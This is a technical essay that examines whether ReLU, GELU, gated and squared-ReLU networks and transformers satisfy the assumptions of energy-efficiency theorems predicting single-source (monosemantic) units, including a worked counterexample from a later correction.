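# Whether ReLU networks and transformers meet the assumptions of source-independence modularity theory

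## What the theory proves and what it assumes

A neural network, in a brain or a computer, responds to each input with a pattern of activity across many units. A *unit*, often called a neuron, is one coordinate of that pattern, a single number that changes with the input. The inputs usually vary in far fewer ways than the network has units. For example, pictures of one object on a table differ in the object's position, its colour and the direction of the light. Variables like these, which generate the data or define the task, are called *sources*.

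The activity of a *single-source unit* depends on at most one source, such as position. The activity of a *mixed unit* depends on two or more. A network has a *modular code* when every active unit is a single-source unit, though several units may share a source. Researchers have found both kinds of unit in brains and in artificial networks. Grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at a regular lattice of locations, are a well-known example of tuning to one variable, but in some recordings from the same region individual neurons respond to both space and reward. In machine learning, single-source units are called "monosemantic" and mixed units "polysemantic".

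In an older neuroscience account, units mix sources because a weighted sum of units that mix them in random nonlinear ways can compute almost any function of the sources. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proves that the most energy-efficient code for independent sources is instead modular, with each unit responding to a single source. The proof starts from two facts, that firing rates cannot fall below zero and that spikes use energy, and adds a few further assumptions. The argument concerns brains, but people cite it as a reason to expect single-source units in artificial networks too, because its ingredients resemble standard parts of those networks. Whether it supports that expectation depends on whether artificial networks meet its assumptions.

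### Why the axes need a reason

It is not obvious that any cost function could favour single-source units, because mixing them need not change the network's output. Let $z$ be the vector of unit activities, and let a weight matrix $W$, the *readout*, recover the sources or targets from $z$. Replacing $z$ with $Rz$, for some rotation $R$, can turn every single-source unit into a mixture of sources. If we also replace the readout with $WR^{-1}$, the output is $WR^{-1}Rz = Wz$, which is unchanged.

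The rotation does not change the usual penalties either. An *activity cost* penalizes the mean squared activity of the units, $\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2$, which stays the same because rotations preserve lengths. A *weight cost* penalizes the squared size of the weights, which also stays the same when the readout rotates. Nothing in a network with only these ingredients favors its own axes over any others.

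A *privileged basis* is a coordinate system that the architecture or the training treats differently from its rotations. In this theory, nonnegativity makes the basis privileged. A cloud of points that fits tightly in the positive quadrant will usually extend outside it after a rotation, and moving it back in requires more energy. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) argue in *Convex Efficient Coding* that the constraint breaks the rotational symmetry and so makes individual neurons meaningful to examine.

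### Theorem 1, step by step

Let $s$ be a vector of $k$ independent sources, each with mean zero, variance $\sigma^2$, and a range that runs from $-a$ to $a$. The theorem considers an *affine code*, meaning that the activity is a weighted sum of the sources plus a constant bias:

$$z = Ms + b.$$

Here $M_{jk}$ is the weight of source $k$ on unit $j$, and $b_j$ is that unit's bias. No unit may go below zero, and the variances of all the units must add up to a fixed positive number $C$, so that the code cannot save energy by setting every unit to zero. Theorem 1 of Whittington and colleagues states that among all such codes, those with the lowest activity energy are modular, meaning that each row of $M$ has at most one nonzero entry.

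The proof is short. The mean square of any quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean. Since the sources average to zero, the mean activity of unit $j$ is just its bias, and the total cost is

$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2 = C + \sum_j b_j^2.$$

The variance term is the same for every code in the competition, so only the biases leave room for savings.

How small can a bias be? It has to lift the unit's lowest value to zero, which means $b_j \geq -\min_s \sum_k M_{jk}s_k$. Independence matters here. If the sources are independent, nothing prevents them from all taking their least favourable values together, those with positive weights at $-a$ and those with negative weights at $+a$. The minimum of the sum is then the sum of the minima, $-a\sum_k |M_{jk}|$. A larger bias than this would only add cost, so at the optimum

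$$b_j = a\sum_k |M_{jk}|.$$

Squaring the sum gives the squares of the individual weights plus all the cross terms. The squares add up to $C/\sigma^2$ over the whole population, because independent sources add their variances without any covariance terms and the constraint fixes the total. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2 = \Big(1+\frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)C \;+\; a^2\sum_j\sum_{k\neq l}|M_{jk}||M_{jl}|.$$

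The first term is the same for every choice of weights. The double sum is positive if any unit has weight on two sources, and zero otherwise. So mixing uses more energy, because a mixed unit needs a baseline high enough for a bad case in both sources at once, and the extra energy grows with the square of the baseline.

The proof shows one weakness of the theorem. Whittington and colleagues give an example of a code that attains the minimum. It puts all the variance into a single unit tuned to one source and ignores every other source. This code counts as modular, but it is useless for any task that needs the rest. Total variance is a crude proxy for information, and a second theorem, described below, replaces it.

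### Two units and two sources

The smallest interesting case has two sources, each uniform on $[-1,1]$, and two units. Then $a=1$ and $\sigma^2=1/3$.

In the axis-aligned code, each unit copies one source with weight 1 and needs a bias of 1 to stay nonnegative. Its mean squared activity is therefore $1/3 + 1 = 4/3$, and the total for the pair is $8/3$. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes one unit carry $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and the other $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$. Each weight vector still has length 1 and each unit still has variance $1/3$, but the lowest value of each before adding the bias is $-\sqrt2$. The bias must therefore be $\sqrt2$, which raises each unit's mean squared activity to $1/3+2=7/3$ and the total to $14/3$.

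The general formula gives the same values. Both codes have $C = 2/3$, so the first term is $(1+3)\times 2/3 = 8/3$. The axis-aligned code has no cross terms, so its total is $8/3$. In the rotated code, each unit contributes two cross terms of $1/2$. These add 2 overall, so the total is $8/3+2=14/3$.

| | Axis-aligned code | Code rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Bias of each unit | 1 | √2 |
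| Cross terms | 0 | 2 |
| Activity cost | 8/3 | 14/3 |

Mixing increases the penalty by three quarters without adding any information. For a rotation by an angle $\theta$, the penalty is $8/3 + 2|\sin 2\theta|$. This has a kink at zero, so even a slight rotation away from the axes raises the penalty in proportion to the angle. Without the nonnegativity constraint, biases are unnecessary and both codes have a penalty of $2/3$. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) uses the same two-neuron picture to explain how details of biology shape the tuning of single cells.

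### What the readout adds

Nobody trains a network with its variance held fixed. In their second theorem, Whittington and colleagues instead derive the pressure to keep variance from a task. The network sees data $x = Ds$, where the matrix $D$ embeds the sources. An affine readout must reproduce those data exactly, $x = Wz + c$, with the squared size of the readout weights held fixed.

The bound on the readout is essential. Without it, a network could shrink all its activity by some factor and enlarge the readout by the same factor, with no effect on the output. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* treats energy costs as the thing that breaks this symmetry of scale. An activity cost alone breaks it too well, since activity then shrinks towards zero and no cheapest code exists. With limited weights the network needs a signal of a certain size to work from:

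$$\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(z_j) \;\geq\; \frac{k^2\sigma^2 d_{\min}^2}{\|W\|^2},$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest factor by which $D$ stretches any direction in the space of sources. In the two-unit example, with $D$ the identity and a squared readout size of 2, this floor is $2/3$, and both the aligned and the rotated code sit exactly on it. The readout cannot tell them apart; the biases can.

By the theorem, the optimal code is then modular, and every source has at least one unit. The theorem requires the columns of $D$ to be orthogonal and equally long, so that each source moves the data in its own direction and by the same amount. It also requires the code to be affine, a condition that was missing from the published version and was added in an October 2026 correction.

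Affinity is a strong assumption, but at least one related result derives it. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study networks trained to classify, where the true log-odds of the classes are linear in the sources. They prove that if a network has at least as many units as the task has relevant dimensions, the part of its activity that the classifier uses must be linear in the sources at the global optimum. Adding nonnegativity and an energy constraint then gives one source per unit, but this step requires exactly as many units as sources, nonnegative sources (they use exponential distributions), and a fixed variance within each class. With surplus units, the classification loss leaves the extra dimensions unconstrained, so they can be nonlinear in the sources. The result therefore gives some support for assuming affinity in small classifiers, but little for assuming it in wide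 networks.

### From independence to range

The proof uses independence to remove the covariances between sources from each unit's variance, and to turn the minimum of a sum into the sum of the minima. Both steps need much less than full independence. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives the weaker conditions they require.

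Their setting is a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes the sources into nonnegative units and decodes them again without error. It minimises the activity cost plus $\lambda$ times the weight cost of the encoder and the decoder. Consider one mixed unit, $w_1s_1 + w_2s_2 + b$, and the option of splitting it into two single-source units, $w_1s_1 + b'$ and $w_2s_2 + b''$. Suppose that the sources are uncorrelated and have mean zero, with ranges centred on zero. The variances cancel in the comparison, and the mixed unit is cheaper exactly when

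$$b^2 < b'^2 + b''^2.$$

Whether splitting a mixed unit into two is better depends on the minimum of the weighted sum of the sources under their joint distribution. With positive weights, if some data point has both sources at their minimum, the mixed unit's bias is $b = b'+b''$, where $b'$ and $b''$ are the biases of the separate units. Splitting is then better because $(b'+b'')^2$ always exceeds $b'^2+b''^2$. If the two sources never reach their minimum together, the mixed unit can use a smaller bias and may be the better option.

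For example, suppose the sources fill a square with corners at $(\pm1,\pm1)$ and a mixed unit gives each source a weight of 1. The unit needs a bias of 2, whose square exceeds the sum of the squared weights ($4 > 1+1$), so the optimum is modular. If the data instead fill a disc of radius 1, the required bias is $\sqrt2$. The two quantities are then equal, and no orientation is better than any other. If the data fill the diamond $|s_1|+|s_2|\leq 1$, the required bias falls to 1 and mixing is better. The best units then carry the sum and the difference of the two sources, whose ranges are independent over the diamond. If the data fill the diamond evenly and the weight vectors have unit length, such a pair has a total mean squared activity of $4/3$, against $7/3$ for units that follow the original sources.

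The sources are uncorrelated in all three cases. When they are correlated, an extra term appears. Write $\bar s$ for the sources with their means removed, flip signs so that no source reaches further below its mean than above it, and let angle brackets denote the average over the dataset. Dorrell and colleagues prove that the optimum is modular if and only if

$$\big(\min \textstyle\sum_j w_j\bar s_j\big)^2 + \sum_{j\neq j'} w_jw_{j'}\langle \bar s_j\bar s_{j'}\rangle \;>\; \sum_j \big(w_j\min \bar s_j\big)^2$$

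for every way of mixing two or more sources. (For a weight vector with one positive entry and zeros elsewhere, the two sides are simply equal.) The covariance term is there because a mixed unit's variance depends on whether its sources reinforce or cancel each other. If two sources tend to rise together, a unit that carries their difference varies little and is cheap. One violated inequality is enough to make some mixing optimal. Since the condition depends on extremes, it can be delicate: the paper exhibits a dataset in which removing one point switches the optimum from modular to mixed.

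The inequality is guaranteed to hold when the sources have *range independence*, meaning that every combination of their extreme values occurs, whether or not the sources are correlated. For example, two sources that are each $+1$ or $-1$ and agree 90 percent of the time have a covariance of 0.8, so they are far from independent. A unit that carries their difference must still cover values down to $-2$, and the left side is $4-1.6=2.4$, which exceeds 2. The optimum stays modular because the sources occasionally disagree.

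This result still covers only encodings of the sources themselves or of an orthogonal embedding of them. Dorrell and colleagues, in *Convex Efficient Coding*, extend it to data that mix the sources through any matrix of full column rank. If two sources push the data in overlapping directions, the weight cost pulls their encodings into overlapping directions as well. This can produce mixed units where an orthogonal embedding would give single-source ones, or the reverse. Unlike in the orthogonal case, the condition also depends on the strength $\lambda$ of the weight penalty. The code in this extension is still affine.

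### The list of conditions

Dorrell and colleagues link their theory to artificial networks in one remark. They write that nonnegativity and weight efficiency have "common analogues" in modern machine learning, namely ReLU activation functions and weight decay. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, replaces negative values with zero. Weight decay, the usual form of a weight cost, shrinks the weights a little at each training step. The analogy covers only two of the theory's assumptions. They name no counterpart for the activity cost, although they say that this cost alone drives modularity in their model.

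A network falls under the theorems if it meets these conditions:

1. The units are nonnegative. No unit's activity goes below zero on any input. Nothing else in the proofs gives the axes of the units a special status.

2. Activity has a cost. The theorems penalise the mean square; Dorrell and colleagues show that the result for range-independent sources carries over to other activity norms.

3. The readout is bounded. Either its squared size is fixed or training penalises it, so that the network cannot escape the activity cost by shrinking its activity and enlarging its weights.

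4. The code is affine in the sources. Each unit is a weighted sum of sources plus a constant over the whole range of the data, with no bends.

5. The readout is affine too, and reconstruction is exact. Dorrell and colleagues give a similar result in which a squared-error term takes the place of exact recovery.

6. The data embed the sources orthogonally. In the second theorem of Whittington and colleagues all sources must also have equal strength. Other embeddings call for the modified condition from *Convex Efficient Coding*, which one can check only if one knows the embedding.

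7. There are more units than sources. The range theorem assumes this, and the reason is easy to see: splitting a mixed unit requires somewhere to put the pieces.

8. The sources are bounded, and they are independent or range-independent. Boundedness matters because an affine unit tuned to a Gaussian source, which has no lowest value, would need an infinite bias. Range independence is sufficient without being necessary; the exact requirement is the inequality above.

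9. Training reaches the optimum. The theorems describe the cheapest code and do not say whether gradient descent finds it. The nearest thing to help comes from Dorrell and colleagues, who show that many of these problems become convex, and so free of false optima, when one rewrites them in terms of the similarities between activity patterns and allows more units than data points. Practical training adjusts weights, usually with far fewer units than that.

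## Does the activation function keep units nonnegative?

The theorems require that no unit's activity falls below zero. In an artificial network this depends on the *activation function*, a fixed nonlinear function that a layer applies to each of its units separately. A standard feedforward layer computes

$$p = W_{\text{in}}x + b, \qquad z = \phi(p), \qquad y = W_{\text{out}}z,$$

where $x$ is the input, $b$ a vector of learned biases and $\phi$ the activation function. Only $z$, the hidden activity, can inherit a floor from $\phi$. The values $p$ before the activation take either sign. So does the output $y$, because $W_{\text{out}}$ usually has negative entries. Even in a ReLU network, then, someone who records $p$ or $y$ is looking at coordinates that nothing holds above zero. In a transformer $y$ goes into the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output,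 and that vector has no floor either.

| Activation | Formula | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0,x)$ | 0 |
| Squared ReLU | $\max(0,x)^2$ | 0 |
| Softplus | $\log(1+e^x)$ | approaches 0 from above |
| GELU | $x\,\Phi(x)$ | about −0.17, at $x \approx -0.75$ |
| SiLU (or Swish) | $x\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ | about −0.28, at $x \approx -1.28$ |
| Tanh | $\tanh(x)$ | approaches −1 |
| Leaky ReLU | $x$ if positive, otherwise $\alpha x$ with a small $\alpha > 0$ | none |
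| SwiGLU | $u\cdot\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ | none |
| GeGLU | $u\cdot\mathrm{GELU}(g)$ | none |

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, and $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. In the last two rows, $u$ and $g$ are different weighted sums of the layer's input.

ReLU, squared ReLU and softplus never output negative values, but GELU and SiLU can output slightly negative ones. SiLU is the $\beta = 1$ case of $x\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta x)$, whose minimum is about $-0.28/\beta$ for $\beta > 0$. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) points out that this function behaves like ReLU when $\beta$ is large, and that when $\beta = 0$ it reduces to $x/2$, which is linear and has no lower bound.

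### Why the floor matters

In the earlier example of two units and two sources, rotating the code by 45 degrees raised the activity cost by 2. Without the requirement that activity be nonnegative, the rotation would not have raised the activity cost.

Any nonlinear function applied to each unit separately treats the axes differently from their rotations, since $\phi(Rp)$ generally differs from $R\phi(p)$. In that sense a tanh or GELU layer has a privileged basis too. But the theorems also require that rotation away from the sources increase the energy.

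Experiments also indicate that nonnegativity helps produce single-source units. Whittington and colleagues imposed it either with ReLU or with an added penalty, $\beta_{\text{nonneg}}\sum_i \max(-z_i,0)$, which discourages negative activity without forbidding it. In their shallow linear networks, removing nonnegativity produced mixed units even with the penalties on activity and weights still in place. Constraints that favour sparse activity, with few units active at a time, did not produce single-source units. They conclude that ReLU helps because it keeps activity nonnegative, not because it makes activity sparse.

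The softer penalty suggests that units need not be strictly nonnegative. It does not show whether GELU is sufficient, though, because GELU does not penalize values between −0.17 and zero.

### How much a small negative floor weakens the effect

A simple way to estimate the damage is to treat GELU purely as a floor at $-c$, with $c \approx 0.17$, and ignore its curvature. In the two-unit example, the aligned units now need an offset of $1-c$ and the rotated units an offset of $\sqrt2-c$. The two costs are

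$$\tfrac{2}{3} + 2(1-c)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{2}{3} + 2(\sqrt2-c)^2,$$

and the gap between them is

$$2 - 4c(\sqrt2-1).$$

The penalty is about 1.72 for GELU and 1.54 for SiLU, compared with 2 for ReLU. Both codes also use less energy than with ReLU, so the penalty rises as a proportion of the aligned code's energy, from 75 percent with ReLU to about 84 percent with GELU and 90 percent with SiLU. Small rotations are still penalized. Near the axes, the penalty grows as $4(1-c)$ times the angle, compared with 4 times the angle for ReLU.

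So far this looks harmless. But the example fixed the size of the activity at 1, and the result depends heavily on that choice. If each source instead moves its unit by up to $a$ in either direction, the gap is

$$2a^2 - 4ac(\sqrt2-1) \qquad\text{for } a \geq c.$$

With ReLU the gap is $2a^2$ at every scale. The table gives the share of it that remains with a lower floor.

| Size of activity, $a$ | Floor of GELU | Floor of SiLU |
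|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 98% |
| 1 | 86% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 30% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

When $a$ is below $c/\sqrt2$ (about 0.12 for GELU and 0.20 for SiLU), even the rotated units stay above the activation function's minimum without an offset. Every rotation then incurs the same penalty, so the argument for single-source units no longer holds.

A wider layer can spread a source over more units, so each unit's activity can be smaller. Whittington and colleagues note that four copies of a unit, each with half the activity and half the readout weight, carry the same signal with the same total energy as the original. That holds for a floor at zero. With a floor at $-c$, each copy's activity can go down to $-c$ without an offset, so spreading a source over more units saves energy. If $n$ units share one source, the squared offsets add up to $(a - c\sqrt n)^2$, which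 reaches zero once $n$ is about $a^2/c^2$. In the two-source example with $a=1$, about 140 units with GELU's floor, or 52 with SiLU's, can carry even the 45-degree code without any offset. The pressure to modularize could therefore vanish in a wide layer with few sources, though a layer with many sources has fewer units for each.

The theory's two penalties have opposite effects on the scale of the activity. A strong weight penalty keeps the readout weights small and the activity large, where GELU acts much like ReLU. A strong activity penalty shrinks the activity towards the range where GELU's lower bound no longer matters. This is awkward for the theory, since the activity penalty is also the term that penalizes rotation.

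These figures are only illustrative, because they treat GELU as a straight line that stops at −0.17. GELU actually flattens as it approaches that minimum and rises back towards zero for more negative inputs, so a unit cannot represent a source linearly all the way down to the minimum. Near zero, GELU is roughly $x/2 + 0.4x^2$, which is nearly linear for small enough inputs and consistent with the vanishing gap in the table. Above an input of about 2, it nearly equals $x$, but a unit confined to that range needs a larger offset than a ReLU unit. Accounting for the curvature would probably change the exact percentages, but the dependence on scale should remain.

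### Gated units

A gated layer multiplies two branches. *Prox* (2026), on speeding up the feedforward layers of language models, writes the SwiGLU version as

$$u = xW_{\text{up}}, \qquad h = \mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}), \qquad s = u \odot h,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. A final matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ then reads out $s$. The gate $h$ never falls below −0.28, but $u$ is an ordinary weighted sum and can take any value. The hidden activity is the product $s$, so it has no lowest value.

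The sign of a SwiGLU unit's activation is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of one column of $W_{\text{up}}$ and the matching row of $W_{\text{down}}$ changes neither the function the layer computes nor the size of its weights. So if a unit in a trained network never went negative, there would be an equivalent network in which that unit never went positive.

In the two-unit example, suppose both gates stay at 1, which happens when the gate's input is about 1.28. The units then copy $u$, so they can represent the two sources, or any rotation of them, with no offset. The energy is $2/3$ either way. This is the unconstrained case, in which the theory gives no reason to expect single-source units.

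A gated layer still has meaningful axes because it multiplies unit by unit. It may well develop single-source units for some other reason, such as a task in which multiplying particular quantities helps, but the nonnegativity argument would not explain them. The same is true of GeGLU, which uses GELU instead of SiLU in the gate.

### What biases supply

In a ReLU layer, the learned bias $b$ can supply the offset that the theorems require. If the sources are centred on zero, the optimal bias lifts the unit's whole range to zero or above, so the rectifier never cuts anything off.

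Without any offset, the energy argument fails even for ReLU. The aligned units become $\max(0,s_1)$ and $\max(0,s_2)$, and the rotated ones become $\max(0,(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2)$ and $\max(0,(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2)$. Each unit's input is symmetric about zero with a mean square of $1/3$, which rectification halves to $1/6$. Mean squared activity therefore totals $1/3$ for either pair, so it no longer favours the sources' own axes. Neither pair carries the full signal, because each unit drops the negative half of its variable. Keeping that half would take a second unit, as in an ON-OFF pair.

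Some transformers omit biases from their linear layers, so a bias can't give their units an offset. A layer can still produce an offset if part of its input stays nearly constant across examples, because the weights on that part act as a bias. Those weights count towards any weight penalty. One would have to measure whether the units in a bias-free network have such an offset.

### Which activations current language models use

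The original transformer used ReLU, and early language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used GELU, according to *Ghost in the Kernel*. Gated units have since largely replaced both. *Prox* describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated unit, used in models such as Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), which studies how to recover a layer's weights from its responses, also reports that the dense Qwen3 models use SwiGLU, and it tests GeGLU on T5-v1.1 and Gemma. Newer proposals use SwiGLU as a baseline. *PowLU* (2026), for example, compares its own activation function with SwiGLU and a clipped variant in language models of up to 124 billion parameters.

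The main exception among recent open models is NVIDIA's Nemotron family, whose feedforward layers use squared ReLU. These models also have attention layers and Mamba-2 layers, a recurrent alternative to attention. *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports squared ReLU both for the hybrid models and for a plain transformer that NVIDIA trained for comparison. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a 62-layer model in which only the 28 feedforward layers apply squared ReLU. Each of those layers has 20,480 nonnegative hidden units, but the vector that passes between layers has 5,120 coordinates that can be negative.

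*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) replaces the plain feedforward layers with a *mixture of experts*, a set of small feedforward networks from which a router picks a few for each token, and again uses squared ReLU. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) scales up Nano's design, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends Super's to 550 billion parameters. *Training nGPT* (2026) describes squared ReLU as part of the Nemotron-3 architecture in general. The newest models, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), start from the weights of Nemotron 3 Super and Nano, so they presumably keep squared ReLU.

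These experts appear to have no gate. If they had one, squared ReLU would not keep their units nonnegative. *LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) introduces the expert design that Super and Ultra adopted, and its general formula for an expert includes a gate matrix. However, the sizes of the paper's test models suggest that the squared-ReLU versions leave it out. The largest has 95 billion parameters and 32 layers, each with 128 routed experts built from matrices of 4,096 by 2,688. With two matrices per expert, the experts have about 90 billion parameters in total. A third matrix for the gate would bring that to 135 billion, far more than the whole model has.

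*Training nGPT* compares squared ReLU with SwiGLU in nGPT, a transformer variant that normalizes its vectors to unit length. SwiGLU reached a training loss about 1 percent lower, and the gap grew with compute. The paper estimates that this is equivalent to speeding up pretraining by 20 to 25 percent, less up to 5 percent because SwiGLU runs more slowly, and it suggests SwiGLU as nGPT's default. If the result carries over to other architectures, developers have a practical reason to replace squared ReLU with units whose outputs have no lower bound.

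Even the Nemotron models fit the theory only in part. Nemotron-H, Nano 2, Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Super all omit biases from their linear layers, so their units are nonnegative but have no direct way to shift a centred source above zero. An active squared-ReLU unit also outputs the square of a weighted sum. If it has weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on two sources, its activity contains the product term $2w_1w_2s_1s_2$, and no bias can make it exactly affine.

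## Is the code linear in the sources once units rectify?

A ReLU unit's activity is affine in the sources when its bias is large enough that the rectifier never cuts anything off. With a smaller bias, the rectifier cuts off part of the range, so the activity is flat on one side of a threshold and sloped on the other, and is no longer affine. The theorems cover only the affine case, although until October 2026 the second theorem of Whittington and colleagues appeared to cover both.

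### The October 2026 correction

The published version of that theorem had no condition on how the activity depends on the sources, and its conclusion was that every optimal code is modular. If its conditions held, it would have covered any positive layer with a linear readout, whatever nonlinear computation came before that layer.

Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the proof, which Whittington and colleagues explain in a corrigendum. The proof solved the readout equation $x = Wz + c$ for the activity and wrote $z = W^+(x-c)$, where $W^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. But when a layer has more units than sources, the readout can ignore some directions of activity altogether. The full solution is

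$$z = W^+(x-c) + (I - W^+W)\,h(s),$$

where $h$ can be any function of the sources. The published proof dropped the second term.

One source and two units are enough to show why this term matters. Suppose the readout recovers $s$ as $z_1 - z_2$. The pseudoinverse gives $z_1 = s/2$ and $z_2 = -s/2$, one of which is negative whenever $s$ is not zero. Adding the same amount to both units leaves the readout unchanged. An affine code has to add a constant, which must be at least $1/2$ if $s$ runs from $-1$ to $1$. A nonlinear code can add $|s|/2$, which is only as much as each input needs. The activities then become

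$$z_1 = \max(0,s), \qquad z_2 = \max(0,-s).$$

This is an ON-OFF pair, in which one rectified unit is active when a variable is positive and the other when it is negative.

The corrected theorem adds the assumption that the code is affine, $z = Ms + b$. It also holds the squared size of the readout at a fixed value, whereas the published version only required it to be finite. It allows activity of exactly zero, which the optimal code reaches at the bottom of each unit's range.

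The affine assumption is the one that matters for ReLU layers. It adds no restriction when a layer has exactly as many units as sources, because every change in the code then changes the readout, and exact reconstruction therefore already forces the code to be affine. Hidden layers usually have more units than sources, so exact reconstruction alone doesn't force their code to be affine.

### A counterexample with four rectified units

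The corrigendum comes with a counterexample, which shows that the error was in the theorem as well as in its proof. It has two independent sources, each uniform on $[-1,1]$, and four units. The data are $x = Ds$ with

$$D = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\\-1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

whose columns are orthogonal and have length 1, as the theorem requires. Take the two axes at 45 degrees to the sources,

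$$u = \frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt2},$$

and give each an ON-OFF pair:

$$z = \big(\max(0,u),\ \max(0,v),\ \max(0,-u),\ \max(0,-v)\big).$$

Every unit depends on both sources, so all four are mixed. The readout subtracts each OFF unit from its ON partner, which recovers $u$ and $v$ exactly. It then rotates them back to $s_1$ and $s_2$ and applies $D$. The rotation and $D$ preserve lengths, so the readout has the same squared size as the subtraction, which is 4 because the subtraction has four weights of size 1.

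For example, the input $s = (0.6, -0.2)$ gives $u \approx 0.28$ and $v \approx 0.57$, so both ON units are active and both OFF units are silent. The readout recovers the sources as $(u+v)/\sqrt2 = 0.6$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt2 = -0.2$.

At most one unit in each pair is active at a time, so the squared activities of a pair add up to the square of its variable. The average energy is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2 = \mathbb{E}[u^2+v^2] = \mathbb{E}[s_1^2+s_2^2] = \tfrac23.$$

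The best affine code with the same readout size uses one unit per source, $z_j = (s_j+1)/\sqrt2$, with readout weights of $\sqrt2$. Each unit has a mean squared activity of $\tfrac12(\tfrac13+1) = \tfrac23$, so the total for the pair is $4/3$. The mixed code has half the total mean squared activity of the code claimed to be optimal in the published theorem.

Whittington and colleagues also prove that no nonnegative code of any kind can cost less than $2/3$ at this readout size. They compare the activity for sources $s$ with the activity for $-s$. The readout must turn the difference between the two into $2Ds$, and since its weights are limited, the difference has to be large: its mean square is at least $4/3$. For nonnegative activity,

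$$\|z(s)-z(-s)\|^2 = \|z(s)\|^2 + \|z(-s)\|^2 - 2\,z(s)\cdot z(-s) \;\leq\; \|z(s)\|^2 + \|z(-s)\|^2,$$

because the dot product of two nonnegative vectors cannot be negative. The sources are symmetric about zero, so the right side averages to twice the energy. The energy is therefore at least $2/3$. A code reaches this minimum only if no unit is active for both $s$ and $-s$, a condition that ON-OFF pairs satisfy.

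### Mixed and single-source pairs cost the same

It would be easy to read the counterexample as evidence that rectified networks prefer mixed units. The corrigendum does not compute the comparison that would decide this, but it takes one more line of arithmetic. Leave out the rotation and give each source its own ON-OFF pair:

$$z = \big(\max(0,s_1),\ \max(0,s_2),\ \max(0,-s_1),\ \max(0,-s_2)\big).$$

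The readout's squared size is again 4, and the energy is again $\mathbb{E}[s_1^2+s_2^2] = 2/3$. Every unit now depends on a single source.

| Code | Type of units | Squared readout size | Activity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best affine code | single-source | 4 | 4/3 |
| ON-OFF pairs at 45° | mixed | 4 | 2/3 |
| ON-OFF pairs on the sources | single-source | 4 | 2/3 |

So the saving comes from rectification, and the modular and mixed versions have the same activity cost. The counterexample shows that not every lowest-cost code is modular, although at least one is.

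The tie holds at every angle, not only at 45 degrees. Let $p$ be any vector of weighted sums of the sources, with each sum represented by an ON-OFF pair. The energy of the pairs is $\|p\|^2$, and the readout can recover $p$ by subtraction. Rotating $p$ and the readout together changes neither the energy nor the squared size of the weights, as in a linear network without the nonnegativity constraint. Mixing adds no energy because ON-OFF pairs need no offsets.

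With four units, the codes that reach the lower bound in this example are exactly the ON-OFF pairs along two perpendicular axes, at any angle. Only one orientation, up to relabelling the units, is modular. A training process that minimized these costs and had no other bias would almost never reach that orientation.

### What this means for a ReLU layer

The corrected theorem requires a ReLU layer to have both a linear readout and units that are affine in the sources, and the first condition does not guarantee the second. The main text of Whittington and colleagues still suggests that a linear readout is enough. They write that the final hidden layer of their deep ReLU networks "linearly projects to the target and so our theory directly applies".

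For many sources, the activity cost even pushes against that requirement. Suppose the sources are symmetric about zero, with variance $\sigma^2$ and range $-a$ to $a$. At equal readout size, the best affine code costs

$$\frac12\Big(1+\frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

times as much as ON-OFF pairs. The ratio is 2 for uniform sources. It is larger for sources that rarely come near their extremes, because the affine code pays for the whole range on every input. An ON-OFF pair can even carry a Gaussian source, which the affine theorems exclude, at a finite cost. If the layer has at least two units per source, minimizing energy therefore leads away from the affine codes that the theorem covers. The exception is a source that takes only the values $-a$ and $a$, where the ratio is 1.

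This also weakens a conjecture by Whittington and colleagues in the same paper, that their constraints encourage every layer to be as modular and as linearly related to the sources as possible. In their counterexample, the lowest-energy codes are nonlinear.

The corrigendum states that the conclusions stand under the corrected assumptions, which match the linear networks in the paper's simulations. It also says that the theorems do not cover nonlinear codes, for which the evidence is empirical. That seems fair. The paper's simulations of ReLU networks did produce single-source units, but the theorems no longer explain why.

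The linearity assumption is easier to meet in a related theorem in the appendix, which concerns categories instead of continuous sources. Each input belongs to one of several equally common categories, and the network must recover a vector for each. Any code that gives each category a fixed pattern of activity is linear in the category labels, however nonlinear the earlier layers are, because there are no intermediate values at which it could depart from linearity. With nonnegative units, a readout of fixed size and no constant term, and equally strong, orthogonal category vectors, the optimal code uses each unit for at most one category. So the theory applies more directly to a ReLU layer that separates a few discrete classes than to one that represents position or brightness. According to the paper, however, a penalty favouring sparse activity could explain the same result for categories.

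### When ON-OFF splitting is optimal

*Convex Efficient Coding* analyzes rectified codes directly, but only for one variable. Dorrell and colleagues look for nonnegative activity from which an affine readout can recover a variable $x$ exactly. They minimize the activity cost plus $\lambda$ times the squared size of the readout. The activity can be any nonnegative function of $x$, so the setup requires neither an affine code nor a ReLU.

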